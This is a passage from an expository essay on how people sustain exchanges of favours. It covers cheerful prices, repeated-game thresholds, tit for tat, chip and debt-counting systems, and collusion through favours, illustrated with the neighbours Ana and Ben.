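These conditions are hard for two neighbours to meet. If Ben has a new baby and eight of his next ten weeks are hard, a quota of five forces him to call three of them easy. If he asks for a larger quota, Ana has to decide whether to believe him, which was the original problem. Illness causes similar trouble, because one hard week tends to follow another. Ana and Ben also can't usually plan 100 weeks ahead. Chips that they earn by helping and spend on being helped can limit their claims in a similar way as the weeks go by.

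### Cheerful prices

Friends may not want to use sealed bids or quotas for a lift to the airport. In *Your Cheerful Price* (2021), Yudkowsky suggests asking a friend for the price at which they would feel cheerful about doing the favour, which is higher than the lowest price they would accept. If Ben values the trouble of giving a lift at €10, he might grudgingly do it for €11, but his cheerful price could be €18. If Ana pays that, she needn't wonder whether he resents it or whether she is using up his goodwill.

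The question may produce more honest answers than haggling because it doesn't invite Ben to work out how much he could get away with charging. But he could still name an even higher price. Even if he is honest, the method can prevent useful exchanges. If the lift is worth €15 to Ana, she will turn down his €18, although both would have gained at any price between €10 and €15. She could tell him what the lift is worth to her and ask whether he would take less, but then they would be haggling again.

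A cheerful price also isn't necessarily fair. It gives Ben a comfortable gain no matter how much is left for Ana, and like any valuation in money, it depends on how rich he is.

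## Keeping an exchange going without enforceable promises

After Ana and Ben agree who does what, by bargaining, bidding or naming a price, they still have to do it. If they care only about themselves and will never need each other again, neither would return a favour, so neither will offer one.

Ana may have a reason to return a favour if she and Ben will probably need each other again. When it is her turn to babysit, refusing saves her 2 today but may lose her all the help Ben would have given her later. This only works if the relationship has no known end. If both know that Ana is moving away on 30 June, neither has a reason to help on that day. Nothing they do on 29 June can then affect the 30th, so neither has a reason to help on the 29th, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the first favour. Models of repeated exchange therefore usually include a continuation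 probability, the chance that the parties will meet for another round.

### The support game

In each round of Vogt and Weesie's support game, chance decides whether Ana, Ben, both or neither needs help. If exactly one of them needs help, the other chooses whether to give it. Both follow a trigger strategy in which they help whenever they can until someone refuses, and then never help again. The threat to stop helping is believable because once one of them has stopped for good, the other gains nothing by helping.

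Ana should help if the cost today is no more than what she expects to gain from the rest of the exchange. Suppose one of them needs help in each round, and it is equally likely to be either. Ana's average gain per round is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Helping costs her 2, so she has to expect at least two more rounds. If the continuation probability is w, the expected number of further rounds is w/(1 − w), which reaches 2 when w is 0.667. Ben gains 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 per round and helping costs him 1, so he needs to expect only 0.4 of a further round, which gives a threshold of 0.286. The exchange survives only if w meets both thresholds, so w must be at least 0.667, Ana's threshold.

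Ana's threshold in the general case is

1 / [θ × (pR + 1 − q)].

- θ is her patience, or what a benefit in the next round is worth to her as a fraction of the same benefit now. For someone fully patient, it is 1.
- p is the chance that only she needs help in a given round.
- R is her benefit-cost ratio, so pR is the help she can expect per round, measured in units of what one favour costs her.
- q is the chance that only Ben needs help, so 1 − q is the chance that she won't have to do anything.

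The threshold falls as her ratio of benefit to cost rises, because she has more to lose by ending the exchange. It also falls if she is more patient or needs help more often, and it rises if Ben asks for help more often. Her cost and benefit affect the threshold only through their ratio, so comparing it with Ben's doesn't require measuring both people's costs and benefits on a common scale.

Impatience has the same effect as a less durable relationship. Ben could value the next round at as little as 43 per cent of the present one before his threshold rose to Ana's.

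An exchange is also harder to keep going when each party needs help just when the other can't give it, as in Vogt and Weesie's example of two neighbouring farmers who suffer from the same bad weather. If no help were possible in half of all rounds, Ana's threshold would rise to 0.8 and Ben's to 0.444.

### Differences that cancel out

Ana's position improves if she needs help more often than the other party. If 70 per cent of the requests are hers, both thresholds are 0.476, and the exchange can survive in a much less durable relationship than before. The table compares this with other cases in which one or the other always needs help and both are fully patient.

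| Benefit-cost ratios (Ana, Ben) | Requests from Ana | Ana's threshold | Ben's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 50% | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 4, 4 | 70% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 2, 6 | 50% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 2, 6 | 70% | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| 2, 6 | 30% | 1.111 | 0.204 |

In the last row the exchange can't last at all, because Ana would lose by it even if it went on for ever.

Vogt and Weesie prove three theorems about such comparisons, holding fixed the sum of the two people's ratios, the sum of their needs and the sum of their patience. If two people are alike in two of these traits, the conditions for exchange are best when they are also alike in the third, as in the first row. If they differ in one trait, a suitable difference in another can compensate, and it does so best when it makes their thresholds equal, as in the fourth row. When all three traits can vary, conditions are best when the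 two people are alike in all three. The proof of this third theorem assumes that exactly one person needs help in each round. Without that assumption, they found a counterexample, but the thresholds in it differ by only 0.0002.

Suppose two colleagues help each other run experiments, and one of them runs experiments more often. The arrangement is more stable if that person's experiments are also shorter, so that each request takes less of the other's time. Making the experiments equally long would make the two colleagues more alike but their cooperation less stable. Vogt and Weesie therefore criticise research on friendship and support that treats each similarity between two people as a separate advantage.

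Models of shared projects give a similar result. *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games* (Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that unequal resources tend to hurt cooperation, but can help if the people with more to contribute are also more productive. *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks* (2025) found the same pattern in the minimum probability of another round needed for full cooperation.

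This applies when both people must do their part. If a job needs only one volunteer, such as rescuing a child from the sea, differences between people usually help, because the person with the most to gain relative to the cost is likely to act.

### Which rates can last

If both always help, the rate of exchange is the number of requests Ana makes for each one Ben makes. Setting each threshold equal to w gives the range of rates at which both keep helping. Ana would stop if the rate fell below 1/(3w − 1), and Ben would stop if it rose above 7w − 1.

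| Continuation probability | Expected further rounds | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 3.2 |
| 0.667 | 2 | 1 | 3.67 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.59 | 5.3 |
| Close to 1 | Very many | 0.5 | 6 |

In a very durable relationship, any rate that benefits both parties can last. Hübner and colleagues prove a version of this result, known as the folk theorem, for contributions to a shared fund. So if Ana and Ben expect to be neighbours for years, repetition alone won't determine their rate. In a shorter relationship, some rates they might consider fair can't be sustained. At a continuation probability of 0.5, the equal-cost rate of 2 is only just sustainable, while the one-for-one, equal-gain and equal-return-on-cost rates all fail because Ana would do better to refuse.

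A rate of 7/3, the 70 per cent case, can survive in a less durable relationship than any other rate. The threshold there is 1/(1 + 2) + 1/(1 + 6), where 2 is Ana's ratio and 6 is Ben's. Such a sum is below 1 exactly when the product of the two ratios is above 1, which is also the condition for any exchange to benefit both. For two identical people, the limit is a ratio of 1. At that limit, according to *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), no strategy can make helping the best response, however long its memory.

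Ana and Ben can't usually choose how often they need help, but they may be able to choose how much help to give. Vogt and Weesie assume that help is all or nothing, and suggest studying the terms of trade by allowing partial favours. Suppose the two need help equally often, Ben always gives full help, and Ana gives a fraction s of a favour, with its cost and benefit reduced in proportion. Ana is then willing to help if 2s ≤ (2 − s)w/(1 − w), where 2 − s is her average gain per round. Ben is willing if 1 ≤ (3s − 0.5)w/(1 − w). Reducing s makes refusal less tempting for Ana and more tempting for Ben. When s is 0.577, both conditions require w to be at least 0.448, whereas Ana's minimum was 0.667 when she gave full favours.

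At that fraction, Ben does 1.73 favours for each of Ana's, which gives them an equal return on cost. The same holds for any two patient people who need help equally often and can adjust the size of their favours. This is a practical argument for equal return on cost, whether or not it is a sound principle of justice, because it makes the stronger of the two people's temptations to quit as small as possible.

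The amounts can also change over time. In an example from Hübner and colleagues, two people pay into a fund that multiplies one person's euros by 1.5 and the other's by 1.1, then splits the total equally. They get the most for their money if the more productive person pays in as much as possible. If both pay constant amounts and each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the more productive person will pay at most €1.98 for each €1 from the other. But if the less productive person skips the first round, the ratio over the whole relationship rises to 2.2. The more productive person still pays in the first round because they expect the other to contribute later.

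### Tit for tat between unequal people

Tit for tat, a milder strategy than the trigger, is to help in the first round and then do whatever the other person did in the previous round. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) study what a person can guarantee with strategies like this when both people choose simultaneously in each round whether to do the other a favour.

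If Ana plays tit for tat in a very long exchange, she gives about as many favours as she receives, whatever Ben does. Their gains would be equal if they had the same costs and benefits, but with their actual numbers, Ana gains 2 and Ben gains 5 for each pair of favours. Dimou and McAvoy call an outcome fair if the gains stay in the proportion they would have if both always helped, here 2 to 5. Tit for tat still guarantees this proportion, though not equal gains. The guarantee is exact only if the exchange never ends, because otherwise Ana's opening favour may go unreturned.

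To keep their gains equal instead, Ana has to return fewer favours. Each of hers costs her 2 and gives Ben 6, which moves the gap between them by 8 in his favour. Each of Ben's moves it by 5 in hers. She should therefore return about five favours for every eight she receives, which she can do as follows:

1. Don't help in the first round.
2. If Ben didn't help in the last round, don't help in this one.
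3. If he did, help with probability 5/(8w).

Dividing by w makes up for the chance that the relationship ends before she can return the favour. Her probability of returning a favour can't exceed 1, so w must be at least 5/8, or 0.625. If w is 0.9, she returns about 69 per cent of Ben's favours. Their expected gains are then equal however Ben behaves. If he is self-interested, he will help every time, because each favour costs him 1 and brings him 3.75 on average.

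Ben can't enforce equal gains in this way. If Ana helped in every round, he would have to do 1.6 favours a round to keep their gains equal, and he can do only one. Only the person whose favour has the larger combined cost and benefit can enforce equal gains. But comparing those totals requires a common scale. If we divide Ben's numbers by ten, his favour moves the gap by 4.1 and Ana's by only 2.6, so he, rather than Ana, can enforce "equal" gains.

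Ana can avoid the problem of scale by aiming for a rate of r favours received for each one she gives, where r is more than 1. To do this, she returns each favour with probability 1/(rw), which requires w to be at least 1/r. For equal return on cost, w must be at least 0.577. She can also aim for an unfair rate. At a rate of 5, each favour Ben does still earns him 1.2 for a cost of 1, so he does best to keep helping even though she takes most of the benefit. William Press and Freeman Dyson, who discovered this class of strategies, found that it includes extortionate ones like this. Ben can defend himself by refusing rates he considers unfair, even when refusing leaves him somewhat worse off.

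The guarantee also depends on Ana sticking to her strategy, which isn't always in her interest. If Ben helped unconditionally, she would do better never to return a favour, so he needs conditions of his own. If he uses a trigger strategy, her first deliberate refusal ends the exchange. To avoid this, she would have to tell him what she is doing or follow an agreed pattern of five favours in every eight.

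Tit for tat can still equalise gains if the inequality keeps reversing. Suppose Ana is busy in odd months and Ben in even ones, and each finds it harder to help, and values help more, when busy. If Ben helps Ana in her busy month, she returns the favour the next month, when he is busy. *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (2026) gives a condition under which tit for tat equalises gains when circumstances alternate, and this example meets it.

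### Mistakes and forgiveness

People forget, fall ill and misread messages. Suppose either Ana or Ben needs help in each round and the continuation probability is 0.99, so they can expect about 100 rounds. If one favour in a hundred fails by accident and both follow the trigger strategy, they can expect the exchange to last only about 50 rounds. A refusal may also reflect a cost that the other person can't see.

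Tit for tat also copes badly with mistakes. Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker (2018), in *Towards Decision Support in Reciprocation*, point out that if one player starts by helping and the other by refusing, they will alternate forever. A single mistake between two players who were both helping starts the same pattern and halves their gains from then on. In a model of evolving strategies, *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) found that any rate of error removed the advantage of repetition when players could respond to the other's last move only in fixed ways. When they could respond with probabilities, the advantage shrank gradually.

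*Hypothetical Minds* (2024), discussing how game-playing agents should treat a tit-for-tat partner, notes that forgiveness can break the cycle of retaliation. How much Ana can safely forgive depends on Ben's benefit-cost ratio, not her own. Suppose she always returns a favour but also helps after a fraction g of his refusals. His helping then raises the chance of her next favour by 1 − g, so he does at least as well by helping as by refusing only if w × (1 − g) × 6 is at least 1. With w at 0.9, Ana can forgive up to 81 per cent of Ben's refusals before he has a reason to take advantage of her, but Ben can forgive only 44 per cent of hers.

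Polevoy and colleagues model people who reciprocate out of habit rather than calculation. In one version, each person's action is a weighted average of their natural kindness and the other's last action. Suppose Ana and Ben are both naturally inclined to help fully and weight the two parts equally. If Ben misses a favour, Ana responds with half a favour, he with three quarters and she with seven eighths, and they soon return to full help. But if Ben is naturally inclined to give only half as much, Ana settles at 83 per cent of full help and Ben at 67 per cent. If Ana has no fixed standard and instead averages his last action with her own, she drifts down to his level, so someone who adapts too readily can lose out to someone stubborn.

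Permanent punishment is the harshest response available, so if the threat of losing all future help can't keep Ana helping every time, no milder threat can. Vogt and Weesie therefore use it to find the limits of cooperation, but they don't claim that people behave this way. As advice, it is usually excessive. With equal needs and a continuation probability of 0.9, Ana would lose about 2.4 if the exchange were suspended for three rounds, more than the 2 she saves by refusing. For Ben, one round is enough. The suspension has to be long only when the continuation probability is near the threshold. At 0.7, Ana's would have to last six rounds. The threat of a permanent break may also not be believable, since both would be better off if they made up.

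A difference between the two parties can help settle who makes the first move. Vogt and Weesie suggest that when a relationship has deteriorated, the person with more to gain from restoring it is likely to offer help without waiting for a return, whereas two equals may each wait for the other. Relative to the cost of a single favour, Ben has five times as much to gain per round as Ana, so he should probably offer help first.

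## Keeping count of favours owed

Ana can't punish Ben's refusals fairly when only he knows how much of a burden helping would have been, as was true of the giver in the experiment by Degan and colleagues. If she stops trading favours after one refusal, a single busy week will end the exchange, but if she forgives every refusal, he has no reason to help.

*Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, 2013) models this problem. In each round, chance gives one of two people, or neither, the means to help the other, and only someone who has the means knows it. One remedy is for both to risk a breakdown in cooperation whenever a round passes without a favour. This works almost perfectly if such rounds are rare, because honest people are then seldom punished. If such rounds are common, and people often can't return a favour immediately, the threat can't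 sustain any cooperation.

The alternative is to count the favours each party does, which both parties can see, rather than judge refusals. A party that does a favour earns a claim to a later one, and a party that refuses earns no claim, whatever the reason.

### One favour at a time

The simplest way to keep count is equality matching, under which a party must return a favour before asking for another. The anthropologist Alan Fiske used the term more broadly. According to *Even up* (Samuelson and Stacchetti, 2017), he used it for one of four basic forms of social interaction, in which people keep doing things for each other without paying.

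Suppose that each week there is a 25 per cent chance that only Ana can help, a 25 per cent chance that only Ben can, and a 50 per cent chance that neither can. If Ana owes Ben a favour, she helps him the first time she can. He then owes her, and she needn't help again until he has repaid her.

Ana could save 2 by pretending to be busy, but she would stay in debt and couldn't ask for anything herself. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's condition for repaying is that the continuation probability is at least

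1 / [1 + p(R − 1)],

where p is the chance each week that a given person can help and R is the benefit-cost ratio. For Ana, this gives 0.8, and for Ben 0.444. These are exactly the thresholds they would face if each could see when the other was able to help and they used a trigger strategy. Equality matching therefore requires no extra patience, but it wastes half of the opportunities, because at any time only one of them is willing to help. Ana's average gain is 0.25 a week instead of 0.5, and Ben's is 0.625 instead of 1.25.

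### Chips

Markus Möbius proposed a looser count in 2001. As Samuelson and Stacchetti describe it, each person helps whenever they can, unless they have already done a fixed number of favours more than the other. We can describe the same rule with chips:

1. Ana and Ben each start with n chips.
2. Whoever is able to help does so, and receives one chip from the other.
3. Someone with no chips gets no help until they have done a favour and earned one back.

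The chips used to count favours can be imaginary, as long as both people remember the balance. In equality matching, there is only one chip, and whoever did the last favour holds it.

Olszewski and Safronov (2018), in *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors*, prove that these rules can bring two people as close as they like to the largest possible total gain, if they are patient enough and have enough chips. Their argument follows Ana's balance. It is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so in the long run it spends equal time at each of its 2n + 1 possible levels, from none of the chips to all of them. Favours flow freely in both directions except at the two extremes, which leaves a share of

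(2n − 1) / (2n + 1)

of the time. With five chips each, that is 9/11, or 82 per cent. Olszewski and Safronov use this share as a lower bound on the gain. Ana and Ben actually do better, because someone without chips still gives favours. Each person misses out only when their own balance is zero, which is one eleventh of the time, so they make 10/11 of the worthwhile favours, or 91 per cent.

The rules keep people honest because a chip is always worth more than it costs to earn. If both people are very patient and start with five chips each, Ana's first chip is worth 3.82 to her and her tenth is worth 2.18, both more than the 2 she would save by pretending to be busy. The first is worth nearly as much as the favour it buys, because with no chips she might soon have to go without help. Once she has nine, she is in no hurry to earn another, so the tenth is worth little more than the cost of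 earning it.

If a party is less patient, the last chips are no longer worth earning. The table shows how many more weeks Ana must expect the relationship to last for her to be willing to earn every chip. Ben needs fewer weeks because his benefit-cost ratio is higher.

| Total chips | Favours made | Weeks Ana must expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 67% | 13 |
| 4 | 80% | 45 |
| 10 | 91% | 253 |

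Going from four chips to ten recovers only another 11 per cent of the favours, but Ana must expect the relationship to last almost five years. Neighbours who expect to move in a year or so should keep a short tally.

Olszewski and Safronov also apply chips to a duty that someone must perform in every round, such as cleaning a shared flat. The weekly job of locking up the hall is a duty of this kind. It costs each person 1 in an easy week and 3 in a hard one. If one person reports an easy week and the other a hard one, the first locks up and receives a chip from the second. If their reports match, they toss a coin to decide who locks up, and no chip changes hands. Someone who runs out of chips has to lock up the next week, easy or hard, and gets a chip for it.

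As under the quota, calling a week hard instead of easy lowers Ana's chance of having to lock up from three quarters to a quarter. This saves her 0.5 on average in an easy week and 1.5 in a hard one, but leaves her with one chip fewer. If she is patient, a chip is worth between 0.75 and 1.25 to her, so she does better to report honestly in both kinds of week. With five chips each, the average cost of locking up is about 1.53 a week, compared with an ideal of 1.5 and with 1.62 under a quota on reports of hard weeks when they planned ten weeks together. Chips also let people carry a balance forward, so nobody has to call a hard week easy because the planning period is about to end. The result can hold even when hard weeks come in runs, although very long runs may break it.

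### When one person needs help more often

So far, Ana and Ben have needed help equally often. The balance of chips depends only on how many favours each does, so it is affected by differences in how often they need help, not by differences in how much they value favours.

Olszewski and Safronov show this with an example in which two people decide each day who gets an apple. Suppose Ana is hungry on three days out of four. On a scale that both accept, the apple is worth 5 to her when she is hungry and 1 when she isn't, and it is always worth 3 to Ben. Only Ana knows whether she is hungry. She says "mine" or "yours", and if Ben objects, nobody eats. The total value is highest, averaging 4.5 a day, when Ana gets the apple on the days she is hungry and Ben gets it on the other days.

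With one-for-one chips, Ana gives Ben a chip when she takes the apple, and he gives her one when he takes it. She takes it on three days out of four, so Ben accumulates chips. When she runs out, he gets the apple the next day whether or not she is hungry, and she gets a chip back.

If θ is the probability that Ana is the one who should get the apple, then with many chips the share of days on which she has none is

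(2θ − 1) / (2θ).

For θ = 0.75, that is a third. According to Olszewski and Safronov, one-for-one chips achieve 1/(2θ) of the efficient total, which here is two thirds. This share counts only the days when Ana's hunger decides who eats. Ben's apples on the other days have some value too, so the actual total in this example is 4 a day, two thirds of the way from the 3 they would get if Ben ate every apple to the best possible 4.5. Giving Ana every apple would also yield 4 a day, without any chips.

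The best division is three apples for Ana to one for Ben, but no number of chips can produce it at a price of one chip per apple. Whoever eats an apple gives the other person one chip, so over a long period each must eat about half of the apples. More patience doesn't help, and more chips stop helping beyond a certain point.

Charging Ana less fixes this. When she says "mine", she pays a chip with a probability of one in three, which they can decide by rolling a die. Ben still pays a chip for every apple. Over four typical days, Ana takes three apples and pays one chip on average, while Ben takes one apple and pays one chip, so the balance no longer drifts. In general, Ana should pay with probability (1 − θ)/θ. Olszewski and Safronov also change the rule for when someone runs out of chips. The person with all the chips then usually, but not always, gets the apple, and each day a chip goes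 back to the other person with probability 1 − θ.

The table shows how often one of them is out of chips.

| Chips each | One-for-one | Ana pays one time in three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 35% | 40% |
| 5 | 33% | 18% |
| 20 | 33% | 5% |

The repair makes things slightly worse when each person has only one or two chips, because someone who runs out waits longer for a new one. As the number of chips grows, the problem shrinks towards zero, so patient people can get as close as they like to the full 4.5.

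### Why the chip price is a rate of exchange

Ana and Ben could avoid the die by using smaller chips. Ana would pay one chip for each apple, and Ben would pay three. Each apple she gave up would then entitle her to three later, so these prices set the exchange rate at three of Ben's favours for each of hers.

We can use the original costs and benefits to see how this affects their gains. Suppose that out of every four occasions when one of them can help the other, Ben can help Ana on three and Ana can help Ben on one. Whoever has no chips must wait for a chance to do a favour before they can ask for one. If they have many chips and are patient, the price Ana pays leads to the following gains per four occasions.

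| Chance that Ana pays a chip | Rate | Ben's favours, out of 3 | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 58% | 1.73 | 1.73 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| 33% | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

Ana does one favour in every case, so only the number Ben does varies. When they trade one for one, Ben does just one of the three favours he could do. If he owes three favours for each of hers, he does all three, which raises Ana's gain by 8 and cuts his own by 2.

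Ben therefore has a reason to defend one-for-one chips, even though they waste opportunities. Olszewski and Safronov call an outcome efficient if it has the largest total, which assumes a common scale. All three rows are Pareto efficient, because Ben can't help Ana more without making himself worse off. On a common scale, the total rises from 7 to 13, and if Ana could pay Ben 2 or more for the change, both would be better off. Without payments, the repair favours whoever needs more help.

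The exchange rate that lets Ana and Ben use every opportunity depends only on how often each of them needs help, not on the usual ideas of fairness. The middle row uses the rate that gives them equal returns on their costs, and at that rate they miss more than two fifths of Ben's possible favours. If Ana needed help nine times as often as Ben, using every opportunity would require a rate of 9, but Ben loses at any rate above 6, so he would leave.

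They also have to know how often Ana needs help. If she is really hungry only half the time but persuades Ben that it is three quarters, each apple counts for less against her balance, so she can take three apples out of four, including some that Ben wanted more. Her balance would look normal, so Ben couldn't tell from it that she had exaggerated.

### More than two levels of need

Charging different people different numbers of chips fails when there are more than two possible levels of need. In an example from Olszewski and Safronov, the apple is worth 1, 2 or 3 to each person, with equal probability and independently each day. The person who values it more should get it, and Olszewski and Safronov let the number of chips charged depend on what both people say.

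If Ana values the apple at 2, claiming 3 raises her chance of getting it from a half to five sixths, which is worth 2/3 to her. If she values it at 3, the same increase is worth 1. The extra charge for claiming 3 must therefore be worth between 2/3 and 1 to her. If it were smaller, she would exaggerate when she values the apple at 2, and if it were larger, she would understate her value when it is 3. The upper limit is 1.5 times the lower one.

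But the value of a chip changes with a person's balance. Under an efficient division, each person gets an average of 11/9 a day. Someone with no chips gets nothing, so she loses 11/9. Someone with all the chips gets every apple, worth 2 on average, so she gains only 7/9. A chip is therefore worth about 11/7 (1.57) times as much to someone who is nearly out as to someone who has nearly all of them. This ratio is just above 1.5, so any fixed charge is either too high for a person with few chips or too low for a person with many.

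When the hall had only easy and hard weeks, the limits were 0.5 and 1.5, a ratio of 3, which left plenty of room. With three levels, random charges can still do better than tossing a coin for the apple, but they can't come arbitrarily close to the best total. One-for-one chips can't even beat the coin toss. Olszewski and Safronov expect that varying the charges with the balance would solve the problem, but they haven't proved it for this example. In a companion paper, they use a more complicated chip system that works for any number of levels in a large class of two-person games, though it is much less like anything neighbours would keep in their heads.

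### Balances that grow and shrink

Varying the price with the balance can also help when all favours are the same size. When Ana has no chips, a favour that costs her 2 earns her a chip worth 3.82, far more than she needs to be willing to do it. Paying her that much uses up the room between the limits, so one of them stops helping sooner than necessary.

Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008), in *Trading Favors*, let the rate of exchange depend on each person's current entitlement, which can grow or shrink over time. They find that people can then do considerably better than with one-for-one chips. As Samuelson and Stacchetti explain, each favour raises the giver's entitlement by just enough to make the favour worth doing. Relative prices fall as a person's entitlement rises. When no favours are being done, the balance drifts back towards the centre and the person who is behind gradually recovers,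 which Hauser and Hopenhayn call forgiveness.

Forgiveness gives the creditor a reason to keep helping, although it also seems to reward people for doing nothing. In Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's model of partial favours, the debtor owes a full favour at first, but a little less after each round in which nobody helps. The creditor can stop the debt from shrinking by doing another small favour.

Suppose two people both have Ana's costs and benefits, each can help in a quarter of weeks, and the continuation probability is 0.95. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's formulas then give these amounts, as fractions of a full favour:

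| Quiet weeks since the last favour | Debtor gives | Creditor gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The two amounts always add up to about 1.09, compared with 1 under equality matching, so the pair achieves 54 per cent of the possible gain instead of 50. This is a small improvement for a more complicated rule. Starting with one chip each would achieve about 67 per cent, and these two are just patient enough to do so. Shrinking debts are more useful to people who can manage equality matching but can't sustain a second chip.

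Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell also find that it can help to start with a "honeymoon", a first round in which both parties can promise full help because neither owes anything yet. If neither helps, they risk ending the relationship. If one does, that person becomes the creditor, and the relationship continues with debts that shrink over time.

### Smaller favours

The first half hour of help is often worth more than the second. Kalla (2010), in *Favor-trading with Concave Utility Functions*, studies two people who sometimes receive something they can share, such as a day's catch of fish. The giver loses exactly as many fish as the recipient gains, but an extra fish is worth more to someone who has none. Some level of equality matching is then always possible, however impatient they are, because a small enough gift is worth almost nothing to the giver compared with what it is worth to the recipient.

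In Kalla's worked example, each person has a 30 per cent chance of a catch in each round, and the utility of a share x is x to the power 0.6. The discount factor, which measures patience in the same way as the continuation probability, is 0.78, just high enough for them to take turns giving half a catch. Their joint payoff is then 0.696, compared with 0.6 if they never share and 0.792 if they always split the catch equally, so equality matching captures half of the possible gain.

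Kalla then adds a neutral state in which neither person owes anything. In that state, whoever has a catch gives 22 per cent of it and becomes the creditor. The other person repays with 28 per cent of a later catch, which returns them both to neutral. The joint payoff from the neutral state is 0.722, or about 63 per cent of the possible gain. They miss fewer chances to share because either can give when they are even. The smaller gifts are also the most valuable part of sharing.

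This arrangement amounts to each person starting with one chip. If a fish were worth the same no matter how many a person already had, people with barely enough patience for equality matching couldn't have sustained the extra state.

### Debts for favours of different sizes

Counting favours gives feeding a cat the same weight as helping someone move house. *Soft transactions* (Lau, 2015) replaces the count with a "soft debt" that grows with the size of each favour. Two people trade as long as neither would owe more than an agreed limit.

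Suppose favours are worth from 1 to 10 units to the recipient, and nobody may owe more than 5. If Ana and Ben are even, she can't get a favour worth 7, because she would then owe 7. If Ben already owes her 3, she can get it and will then owe 4. The limit therefore rules out some worthwhile favours. Lau proves that no equilibrium in this setting can include every worthwhile favour, though patient people who use chips can sometimes come close.

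Lau gives a sufficient condition for the limit to hold when every favour costs the giver the same fraction of its value to the recipient. If the person asked can help half the time, the arrangement works when favours cost less than 71 per cent of that value with a discount factor of 0.99, or less than 18 per cent with a discount factor of 0.9. This fits the common pattern in which people ask close family for large favours and acquaintances only for small, easy ones.

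In Lau's model, the recipient must also agree to the favour, because accepting help uses up credit that Ana might need for something more important. Most other models assume that nobody refuses help. Lau calls the resulting drop in the value of Ana's future relationship the soft price. If Ben offers her a lift, she can compare its soft price with a taxi fare and turn him down without being rude or irrational. Since they have no shared currency, the soft price Ana pays can differ from the one Ben receives, so they may fail to agree on a favour that is worth more to her than it costs him.

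### Settling up with money

Samuelson and Stacchetti ask when people should pay each other instead of adjusting what they owe. They assume that both people can see when a favour is possible and what it would cost, unlike in the models with hidden opportunities. They think this assumption is often a good approximation for people who know each other well.

In one example, two people have one opportunity for a favour each round. Three quarters of the time the favour is small, costing the giver 1 and bringing the recipient 11/3. Otherwise it is large, costing 3 and bringing 7. Each person is equally likely to be the giver, and they expect one more round on average. They can sustain the small favours, which gives each an average gain of 1 per round. But neither will do a large favour without payment. Even if the giver never did another favour and the other person did every favour they could, the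 giver's expected future benefit would be only 2.25, less than the cost of 3.

A voluntary payment solves this. If both parties do all the favours, each gains an average of 1.5 per round, so the relationship is worth 1.5 to each. Someone who receives a large favour is therefore just willing to pay 1.5 to keep it going. That payment brings the giver's net cost down to 1.5, so the giver is just willing to help. Payments are needed in only a quarter of rounds, and the small favours continue without anyone keeping count.

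Samuelson and Stacchetti compare their model with Robert Ellickson's 1991 study of neighbours in rural Shasta County, California. The neighbours usually kept a rough sense of balance and made no payments. When the balance strayed too far, one of them made a transfer to restore it. In the model, payments stay rare only if each extra euro is worth about the same to the person who receives it. If larger payments bring less and less extra benefit, the best arrangement has a payment in every round, because several small payments lose less value than one large one.

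### When favours harm outsiders

Chips can also help bidders collude, as Olszewski and Safronov show for two bidders in repeated auctions. Before each auction, the bidders tell each other whether they value the item highly. The one who values it more makes a tiny bid and the other bids nothing. If they value it equally, they toss a coin to decide who bids. The winner then gives the loser a chip. Each item goes to the bidder who values it more, unless one of them has run out of chips, but the seller gets almost nothing.

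Two firms that sell the same product can keep count of favours without talking. For example, each firm's cost is equally likely to be €2 or €6, and only the firm knows which. One customer wants one unit and will pay up to €10. A firm with a low cost charges just under €10 and a firm with a high cost charges €10, so each price reveals the cost. A firm that undercuts the other makes the sale and owes its rival a chip. With patience and enough chips, their combined profit approaches an average of €7 per sale. If they competed and knew each other's costs, the firm with the lower cost would charge no more than its rival's cost. The price would then average €5, and their combined profit would average €2. Olszewski and Safronov build on a model of collusion by Susan Athey and Kyle Bagwell, in which firms also repay each other with future market share.

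In both cases, the chips help the two parties maximise their combined gain. The firm with lower costs usually makes the product, so the arrangement wastes little, but the customer pays almost twice as much. A regulator who looks for payments between the firms won't find any, because the firms settle their debts by letting each other win.

Favours can harm outsiders within a community too. Samuelson and Stacchetti describe a model by Bramoullé and Goyal in which people always hire from their own group, even when the best person for the job belongs to another. Under some conditions, a group gains by doing this and the other group loses, but if both do it, both lose.

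## Exchange in groups through tokens, markets and networks

In a group, the person who can help Ana today is often someone she has never helped. Suppose Ana can babysit for Ben, Ben can repair Carol's bicycle, and Carol can drive Ana to the airport, but no two of them can exchange favours directly. They can all still gain if helping Ben earns Ana a claim that Carol will honour. With a separate tally for each pair, Ana couldn't use the credit she earned from Ben to get help from Carol, and a group of 20 would need 190 tallies.

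The group could instead record who refuses to help. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, study a simple version in which people help only those with few past refusals. They find that it can't reliably sustain ordinary favours, where helping takes the same effort whatever the other person does. Ben is supposed to refuse people with bad records, but refusing them damages his own record and saves him effort just as much as refusing anyone else would, so he has no reason to treat good and bad neighbours differently. The group could excuse justified refusals, but it would then need to know the history of everyone he refused, and of everyone they had refused.

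Transferable chips avoid this problem. Ben earns a chip only if the person he helps has one to give, so he has a reason to help those who have helped others.

### The babysitting co-operative

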